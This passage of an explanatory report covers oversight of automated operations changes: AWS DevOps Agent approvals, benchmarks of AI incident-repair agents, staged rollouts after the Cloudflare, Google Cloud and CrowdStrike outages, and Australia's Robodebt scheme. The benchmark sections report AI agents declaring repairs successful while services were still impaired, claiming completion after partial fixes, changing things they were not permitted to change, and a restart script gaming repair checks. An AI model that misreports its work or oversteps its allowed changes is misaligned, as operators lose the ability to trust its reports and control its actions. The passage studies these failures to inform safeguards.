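Amazon has been more cautious with its DevOps Agent. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, the agent gained the ability to make changes, which Takayama (2026) tested within days in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*.

AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that starts investigating automatically when it learns of an incident and then proposes a repair. It must wait for a person's decision before making each change. If the person approves, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on those resources. The customer can limit what the agent may ever do, and AWS offers a ready-made policy for this limit that allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. Takayama found the policy rather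 broad, but the agent never has all of that access at once.

AWS also keeps a list of operations the agent may perform. In Takayama's first test, someone had removed a firewall rule, so an application could not reach its database. The agent worked out a repair but could not carry it out because restoring a firewall rule was not on the list. In the second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked the button, and the application recovered.

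The agent will not delete anything, even if a person approves it. Anyone who wants to delete a database or server has to do it themselves, with their own credentials. This is a sensible precaution because it prevents a careless approval from causing the worst kind of loss.

AWS describes another arrangement, in which DevOps Agent passes its diagnosis to the coding agent Kiro. Kiro writes the repair as a pull request, a developer reviews it, and the usual release process puts it into production. This takes longer than clicking a button, but it helps teams that keep their infrastructure as code. If an agent repaired the live system directly, the configuration files would still describe the broken state, and the next release might undo the repair.

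Under either arrangement, the service stays broken until someone is available. An agent that could repair a missing route at 3 a.m. has to wait for a person who will almost certainly approve such a simple fix.

### How well agents find the cause

Benchmarks provide some of the evidence that the companies don't publish. In early results, agents resolved only 11.4% of the incident scenarios in *ITBench* (2025), a set of tests from IBM. The best model solved about 11% of the 335 real failure cases in OpenRCA, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Later versions of both benchmarks have harder or easier rules, so comparing these scores with the newer ones below gives only a rough measure of progress.

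Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs and supervises groups of containers. Each agent gets a saved record of the incident and has to list every component that caused it. An agent that misses a cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so naming the only cause and one wrong component scores 50%. Each model attempts every incident three times. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

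A correct answer in the original OpenRCA gives one or two causes within a 30-minute window, each with the faulty component, the reason and the time it began (*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, 2026). In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 90 cases from OpenRCA, its successor OpenRCA 2.0, ITBench and other collections. They counted an answer as correct if the agent's first choice was a faulty component, which is easier than also giving the reason and the time. They also removed cases whose data contained no evidence of the fault.

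They found that agents did best when they could decide for themselves what to examine. Simple setups, such as giving a model the data and letting it write its own queries, were right in 65–77% of cases on average with three mid-tier models. Specialised agents from earlier research, which follow partly fixed procedures, were right in 16–53% with the same three models. One of these specialised agents never saw the logs if the procedure it selected had no step for reading them. The simple setups did best, at 74–87%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the three mid-tier models, and with two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These results support Google and AWS's approach of giving agents a lot of freedom to investigate but strictly limiting the changes they can make.

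*DataTrace* (2026) notes that OpenRCA 2.0 found many correct diagnoses lacked adequate evidence. An engineer who has to approve a repair therefore needs to see both the agent's conclusion and the log lines or measurements that point to the cause.

### How well agents repair the fault

Diagnosis and repair are partly separate skills. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems on live test systems and graded diagnosis and repair separately. The Stratus agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the best repair rate, at 78.5%. When agents diagnosed the fault correctly, their repairs succeeded 68–89% of the time, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added distractions. When the diagnosis was wrong, 22–62% of repairs still succeeded, either because a familiar remedy happened to work or because the agent kept trying until something did.

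The distractions, which were brief, harmless disturbances of the kind that occur in any large system, cut Stratus's repair rate with Sonnet 4.6 to 61.1%. Clark and colleagues observed that agents tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause, and sometimes ignored evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit that explanation. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors, but the agents blamed the application and none proposed checking the disk.

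Benchmark results also depend heavily on how the benchmark decides that a repair has worked. Clark and colleagues report that a simple program that keeps restarting containers could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert without removing the fault. Microsoft's example has the same weakness.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers built 20 tasks on three working applications (a chat service, an online shop and a business management system). In each task, they broke something and gave the agent an hour to repair it while simulated users kept sending requests. To pass, the agent had to change only what the task allowed and leave protected data intact. The service also had to run normally for three minutes after the agent finished, and the repair had to hold when the researchers restarted the service or triggered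 the fault again.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% across its settings, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. The ten models failed 1,948 times in total, and many failures had more than one cause.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The original fault or the damage from it remained | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
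| The agent reported success while the service was still impaired | 756 |
| The agent changed something it was not allowed to change | 448 |

The agents were fast, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents reported success too early, for example before a backlog of requests had cleared. Others kept making changes and broke what they had just repaired. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts, and they declared the job complete in 549 of those.

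For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. Fu and colleagues suggest that agents should test the service under load and then leave a working repair alone. An operator can enforce the testing by using a separate monitor to determine when an incident is over. Google's AI Operator partly does this by waiting for the alert to clear, although a restart might also clear the alert without fixing the fault.

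The tests rarely compare agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison from another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. Databases hold the data whose loss would harm companies most, so this gap is a reason to keep people in charge of database repairs even after agents are allowed to handle restarts alone.

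Incidents in these tests also arrive one at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at any moment. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent could act for just under two minutes at a time. Agents earned a third of the credit for grouping the right alerts, a third for finding the cause and a third for repairing it in time. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no AI came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

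The researchers also measured how many requests failed or were slow compared with a run in which nobody intervened. Several agents using Kimi K2.5 made the service worse than doing nothing, in one case by 50%, while eight of nine agents using GPT-5.6 Luna improved it. Tian and colleagues tested only these two models and chose a harsher hour than most engineers ever face. Stronger models would probably score higher, but an agent that handles single incidents well may still need a person, or a limit on its actions, when many things break at once.

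### When waiting costs more than a wrong repair

As with permission prompts, a review is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. During an outage, though, the main drawback is the delay rather than the reviewer's time.

Suppose an outage costs $500 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, so waiting costs $5,000. Suppose also that one in ten of the agent's repairs would make matters worse, and that the engineer would catch half of those. If a harmful repair adds $20,000 to the loss, the engineer's review saves $1,000 on average, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should act alone. If a harmful repair could take down a whole region and add $1 million, the review saves $50,000 on average, and the agent should wait.

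In the second case, waiting for sign-off and acting alone would cost the same only once the agent's harmful repairs fell to one in 100. Restricting what a bad repair can do may be easier. If a gateway like Actus reliably kept the extra loss below $100,000, the agent could act alone even if one repair in ten were harmful.

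## Releasing changes in stages: the Cloudflare, Google Cloud and CrowdStrike outages

A staged rollout can limit the harm from a faulty change even if every reviewer has missed the fault, but only if the change goes through the stages. Cloudflare, Google Cloud and CrowdStrike all released their software in stages but sent configuration or data to every machine at once, and changes sent this way started three large outages in 2024 and 2025. No AI agent caused these outages, but any automated change that skips the stages can do similar harm.

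### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Every request passes through a program called the core proxy, where a machine-learning model scores how likely the request is to come from a bot. The model uses about 60 traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt the file that lists these features, and Cloudflare sent the new version to its whole network to react quickly to new kinds of bot.

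According to the post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, the trouble started at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the database's permissions. The query looked up a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. Until then, it could see only one set of columns. With the new permissions, it also saw the underlying tables and listed the same columns again. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most that the proxy had reserved memory for. The newer version of the proxy had no code to handle this error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, and customers who blocked bots started blocking real people. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, and the post-mortem doesn't explain how the count passed 200.)

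Engineers were applying the new permissions gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, went down at the same time by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop the faulty files until 14:24. Most traffic recovered six minutes later, after they sent out an old version of the file. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's internet monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

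Changing the database gradually gave no protection because the file built from it still went everywhere at once. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December for a similar reason. Engineers were using the gradual system to enlarge a memory buffer, which would protect customers from a newly discovered security hole, when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years, according to Cloudflare's second post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

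Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed two weeks later, acknowledges that the company released new software in stages but not configuration changes. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free accounts, and the release system could reverse it without human intervention.

### The same gap at Google Cloud and CrowdStrike

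Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report on its outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether a request to its cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the new code region by region without trouble, because the code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system; thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025) traces it to an automated quota update. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control kept crashing and restarting everywhere.

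Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and used an off switch that the developers had included. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted GitLab's code-hosting service for 2 hours 56 minutes.

Google says a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, because engineers would have turned on the check one region at a time, starting with internal projects. But the flag would have done so only if a policy with blank fields had appeared during that rollout. If the check had already been on everywhere by 12 June, the policy would have caused crashes everywhere. Google also promised to spread global data in increments, with time to detect problems, which addresses this risk more directly.

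CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out new detection rules that crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the software itself went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules had neither protection, because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new threats.

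CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template for these rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every test and every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The first rule that required a specific value made the software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones had worked. A canary release to a hundred computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

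| | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Google Cloud, June 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Released in stages** | Proxy software | Code for the quota check | Security software |
| **Sent everywhere at once** | Feature file | Quota policy | Detection rules |
| **Time to stop the fault** | 2 hours 56 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| **Recovery** | Complete after 5 hours 38 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region | About 99% of Windows sensors online ten days later |

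CrowdStrike withdrew its rules faster than Cloudflare stopped distributing its file, but CrowdStrike's recovery took much longer because withdrawing the rules didn't fix computers that had already crashed.

### The steps of a staged rollout

An online shop that wants to replace its checkout page could release it like this:

1. The developers put the new checkout behind a feature flag and leave the flag off. Installing the code then changes nothing for shoppers.
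2. The team turns the flag on for its own staff, and then for a canary of 1% of shoppers.
3. A monitoring program compares the canary with shoppers who still have the old page at the same time of day. It counts errors and also completed orders, because a page with a missing "buy" button may load without any error.
4. The rollout waits for a set period, to collect enough data and to give slower problems time to appear.
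5. If a measurement crosses a limit that the team chose beforehand, the release system halts the rollout without asking anyone.
6. It then rolls back the change, by turning off the flag or reinstalling the old version, and alerts the team.
7. If the measurements stay normal, it moves on to a larger group and repeats steps 3 to 6.

At Cloudflare, each team has to define for its own service what to measure, the release schedule and the response to a failure. People therefore make these decisions before the release, and nobody has to be awake when a measurement crosses its limit.

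Release schedules vary a lot. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach every region. The payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. Stripe doesn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

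### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary for ten minutes. The canary handles 6,000 requests. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, the team expects 6 failures. A fault that raises the rate to 1% causes about 60 failures, far more than chance would plausibly produce. A fault that raises it to 0.15% causes about 9, but a healthy release would also produce 9 or more about 15% of the time.

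The smaller fault still causes an extra 43,200 failed requests a day once every shopper has the new version. The team could set the limit at 9 failures, but that would halt 15% of its healthy releases. At 50 releases a week, engineers would get seven or eight false alarms and would probably start overriding them.

A longer wait makes the two cases easier to distinguish. After two hours, the canary has handled 72,000 requests, and the team expects 72 failures if the release is healthy and 108 if it has the fault. If the system halts any release with more than 90 failures, it stops about 2% of healthy releases and about 95% of those with this fault.

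A canary of 10% would handle the same 72,000 requests in 12 minutes, but it would expose ten times as many shoppers to a severe fault. If a release fails every request and the system takes a minute to halt it, a 1% canary fails 600 requests and a 10% canary fails 6,000. Starting small and then widening the release catches severe faults while few shoppers are exposed, and the later stages have more traffic in which to detect subtle ones.

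Small companies benefit much less. With 10 requests a second, a 1% canary would take more than eight days to handle 72,000 requests.

### What Cloudflare changed, and the outage of February 2026

The faults at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike were obvious enough that even a short canary stage would probably have caught them. But in November, Cloudflare argued that its feature file had to spread rapidly because attackers change tactics quickly. By December, it had concluded that near-instant changes were useful but "rarely necessary", and promised to put configuration through the same stages as software by the end of March 2026.

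Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a change made as part of this work caused another outage on 20 February, before Cloudflare had finished. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet in blocks called prefixes. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, someone had to do it by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky and wrote a task to automate it.

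Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The address system ignored the filter and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes had disappeared from the internet. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what the task would do on its own.

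Tuber and Trumic write that some customers were unaffected because the change took effect iteratively. The change was gradual only because the task took time to work through its list. At about 22 prefixes a minute, it would have finished in a little over three hours. A staged version would have removed a few prefixes, checked whether their traffic had stopped, and halted if it had. A dry run would also have helped, since anyone who expected a handful of deletions would have questioned a list of 4,306 prefixes.

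Stopping the task did not restore what it had deleted. Many customers could announce their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to restore those settings on every machine, which took until 23:03, more than five hours after the first deletion. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. With a limit of 50 prefixes, the breaker would have stopped the task in just over two minutes.

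By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented the two outages of 2025. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, Cloudflare decides for each product whether to let traffic through or block it. Keeping the last good file would have prevented the November crashes even without a canary, though bot detection would have been slightly outdated. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a fault can affect free accounts without affecting the others.

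Cloudflare has also turned the lessons from its outages into written rules, and AI reviewers check every code change against them. Changes that the AI flags as possible violations need an additional manual review. Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but it doesn't describe a trial that confirms this.

Another outage in 2026 shows that dividing a system into regions can contain a fault, though it is not evidence about staged releases. Google Cloud (2026) reports that fibre maintenance in Oregon disrupted dozens of its products for 2 hours 22 minutes on 20 August. Services in other regions kept working.

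### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults take longer to appear than any stage lasts. Suppose a new version slowly uses up memory and crashes after 30 hours. On Vercel's schedule, it would reach all users after 24 hours, and measurements would be normal throughout the rollout. The first servers would fail six hours later and the rest would follow.

A decline in quality can take weeks to show. paddo describes a post-mortem in which Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regression. It has since promised longer waits and gradual rollouts for such changes, but error counts would have stayed normal in this case, so a gradual rollout would help only if something measured code quality.

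Others affect too few people to show up in a canary. If one request in 10,000 uses a particular feature, a canary of 6,000 requests has about a 55% chance of including no request that uses it. The people in the canary may also differ from everyone else. Cloudflare's December bug affected only websites that used both the older proxy and a particular set of security rules, so a canary on the newer proxy would not have revealed it. Releasing to free customers first has the same weakness for features that only paying customers use. paddo also cites an outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door in October 2025 that lasted eight and a half hours despite a staged rollout. The outage involved two versions of the control system, and Microsoft had no test that covered both at once.

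When a change destroys data, a canary release reduces the number of users affected but doesn't protect the users who receive it. If a shop has 200,000 customers and a faulty release erases order histories, a 1% canary still erases the histories of 2,000 customers. The shop can restore those histories only if it has a backup or delays deletions, as Railway began doing after the PocketOS incident.

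Turning off a feature flag won't undo a release if the old code needs a database column that the new version has removed. paddo recommends adding the new column first, keeping both long enough to allow a rollback, and removing the old one last. Emails, payments and apps already installed on phones can't be recalled, so a company needs to prepare a correction in advance, such as a refund.

A wrong compliance decision can harm someone without causing a technical error. Suppose a bank releases a new fraud check to 1% of its 50,000 customers, and the check wrongly freezes the accounts of all 500. The servers still respond normally, but those customers can't pay their bills. Before widening the release, the bank would need to count the accounts the check freezes and have someone examine a sample of them.

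### Rolling back when changes overlap

Agents are increasing the number of releases. Vercel's Guillermo Rauch said in June 2026 that coding agents trigger more than half of the platform's roughly six million daily deployments, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that never reach the public. paddo also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which show a 31.3% rise in the number of changes merged without any review. When more changes skip review, teams have to catch more faults during the rollout.

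If each rollout takes 24 hours, a team that starts four a day has four in progress at any time, and quadrupling its releases raises that to sixteen. Cloudflare already releases one of its systems, the Workers runtime, more than 50 times in a week, often with several versions rolling out at once. When errors rise, the team has to work out which version caused them, or whether two versions fail only when they run together.

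A team can put many changes into one release to reduce the overlap, but this makes each release riskier. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a release with 40 changes has about a 33% chance of containing at least one. Rolling back the release also removes the changes that worked.

Rolling back a release can undo later fixes, a risk that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". The old code may also be unable to read newer data. Suppose that one morning a shop releases a change that miscalculates tax on some orders. By the time an accountant notices in the afternoon, 30 more changes have gone live, and one of them stores delivery addresses in a new format. The version from before the tax change might be unable to read those addresses. The team could remove only the tax change, but later changes may depend on it.

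Google's engineers propose relying heavily on feature flags and other settings that can disable faulty code at once and leave everything else in place. This would work well in the tax example. But a flag has to exist before the fault appears, and turning it off is itself a change to production. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a kill switch, a setting for quickly disabling a rule. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. Flags also multiply the states a system can be in, and ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams could test.

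Their second proposal is "AI-Assisted Fix-Forward", in which an AI system writes and releases a small patch instead of undoing anything. This avoids the problem of intervening changes, but the patch is another automated change made in a hurry. In incident-repair tests by Fu and colleagues, agents often reported success while the service was still impaired. A patch therefore needs its own canary, and users still face the original fault while the canary runs.

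Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect fixed waiting times to become a bottleneck, and want "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts" that continuously check a system's health and advance at machine speed. They report no results and don't describe how such a system would make its decisions. It could plausibly halt obvious faults within seconds and give doubtful releases more time. But however fast its analysis, it would still have to wait for enough data. The fault that raises the shop's failure rate to 0.15% would still take about 72,000 requests to detect reliably, and the memory fault would still take 30 hours to appear.

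## Robodebt: automated compliance notices without a human check

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to claim debts from people who had received social security payments. The government had no proper legal basis for the debts it claimed from about 433,000 of them. The scheme became known as Robodebt, and its main online version was called the Online Compliance Intervention. The software had bugs, but the unlawful debts came from a calculation it performed as designed.

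### How a yearly total became a debt

Australian benefit recipients report their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and their payments shrink once those earnings pass a threshold. The tax office holds the total that each employer paid a person during the financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two figures for years.

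A mismatch used to start an investigation. The Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, described the old process in its 2023 report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length. Each year, officers chose about 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. According to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry, these checks cleared about 25.5% of the mismatches in 2009–10.

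Robodebt removed the officer from most cases:

1. The system compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, it sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the figure online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This is income averaging.
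4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office has A$26,000 on file, and averaging spreads that evenly across all 26 fortnights.

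| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| **13 fortnights in work** | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| **13 fortnights on benefits** | A$0 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, and the penalty adds A$585, even though the person owes nothing.

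The system would have found no debt if the employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year. But employers only had to give the tax office a yearly figure, and 49.1% of the records the tax office sent in 2016 covered a full year. Some of the people in those records had presumably worked all year, but it was impossible to tell which from the records alone.

Correct dates wouldn't have helped people with irregular shifts. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission adds in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging could also miss a real overpayment. Under the same invented benefit rule, someone who was on benefits all year and hid a single payment of A$2,600 would have an average income of A$100 a fortnight, so the system would find no debt.

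### The burden of proof

Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof by requiring recipients to pay debts they could not disprove.

Recipients often had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. The department had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, but it now left the task to recipients, who had no such powers.

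Many people never had a real chance to answer. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. It left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and the system treated silence as a failure to explain the difference. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version, had debts calculated by averaging.

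Replying could also create a debt. The person in the example might log in and confirm the A$26,000 shown, because it was the correct total for the year. Nobody warned recipients that the system would then average the figure. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either, so people who wanted to object had trouble finding out what was wrong.

Under Robodebt, a mismatch between income records and the income a recipient had declared was enough to start a claim against them. The European Data Protection Supervisor would refer such a mismatch to a person.

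### What Robodebt cost

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts, an average of about A$4,100 per person. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. In May 2020, it promised to refund that money and later cancelled the unpaid debts.

Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned a steady income. This did not clear everyone who had received a letter. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 got no money from the first settlement, largely because the government had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. Comparing the records could therefore uncover a real overpayment,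 although averaging could not prove it.

People told the court about financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of being branded welfare cheats. Some had considered suicide. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt he did not owe. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebts.

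The government paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and former recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Most eligible people can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment of their losses. Close relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

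SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme and the other measures in its budget package had been expected to save A$1.7 billion. The last individual payments are due by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

### Would a human reviewer have stopped it?

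IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", a remark apparently made by the lawyer Raymond Sun. The scheme's history gives reason to doubt that human involvement would have been enough. In 2015, before the online system, the department ran a manual version, which its successor, Services Australia, lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Staff handled these cases, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond.

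A reviewer with those instructions would open the file in the example, see A$26,000 and no reply, check the division and approve a debt of A$5,850. A second reviewer would approve it too. Even a fully attentive reviewer would find that the calculation followed the rules, so approval fatigue would not explain these approvals.

An officer under the old process would probably have asked the employer for dates and learned that the job had ended halfway through the year. That officer had to find evidence of a debt, whereas a reviewer under Robodebt's rules would only have had to confirm that no evidence contradicted it. Restoring human review would have helped only if the reviewer also had the old duty to investigate.

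The department wanted to examine 866,857 mismatches from the first three financial years alone. Investigating them all would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The expected savings depended on avoiding this work.

It could have investigated a sample. If a quarter of the mismatches were harmless, as in 2009–10, a random sample of 20 would have had a 99.7% chance of including at least one harmless mismatch. The true share was probably higher, because officers in 2009–10 had picked the most suspicious files. The reviewers would have had to compare each debt with payslips or employers' records, because repeating the system's calculation would not have exposed the harmless mismatches.

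The department introduced the online system in stages. It began with a limited release in July 2016, the last part of which involved around 1,000 people, and moved to 20,000 letters a week in September. The department expanded the system without properly evaluating the 2015 trials, even though their low response rate already suggested that the system would raise most debts by averaging.

### Approving a case and approving a method

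A caseworker can approve an individual case by using payslips and a calculator to check whether the evidence shows that the person owes the debt. Someone with legal authority has to approve the method itself, by deciding whether the law allows the government to calculate debts this way. That decision requires a legal opinion, ideally before the first letter goes out.

Individual cases still need checking even when the method has legal approval. Robodebt sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. A caseworker with a payslip could have spotted this error, which a lawyer reviewing the rules would probably have missed.

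In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation, but by March the proposal for Cabinet said it would not. The proposal also left out averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme based on this description, like someone who approves a command without seeing its effects.

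The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely told him that the department had since changed the process to address it. He concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

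The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and it referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. The reliability of independent approval therefore depends on the information the reviewer gets about the method.

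Appeals did not stop the method either. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those debts as directed but kept averaging other recipients' income. It could have appealed to get a clear ruling on the method, but did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so recipients could not easily learn that others with the same kind of debt had won.

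When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November, the government stopped raising debts from tax data alone and, in another case, accepted a court declaration that an averaged debt was invalid.

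### What carries over to AI

Robodebt used fixed rules and no machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that because the algorithm was comparatively simple, its harms were entirely predictable. Anyone could have found the error quickly by testing the algorithm on a person who had worked for only half the year.

Even so, Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that AI shares several risks with other automated decision systems, including error, bias, and weak transparency and accountability. An AI system can repeat one wrong assumption across hundreds of thousands of cases, as a simple formula can. It can also treat a failure to reply as evidence, or leave people to disprove a conclusion they don't understand.

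An AI agent's method may be harder for lawyers to approve than averaging, which they could assess because a single sentence describes it. An agent asked to estimate someone's fortnightly income might average a yearly total in one case and use bank deposits in the next, with no written rule for choosing between them. A lawyer could instead approve a limit that ordinary software enforces, such as a ban on raising a debt without dated pay records for each fortnight. That limit would have blocked the debt in the example, whichever method the agent used.

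### Reforms up to 2026

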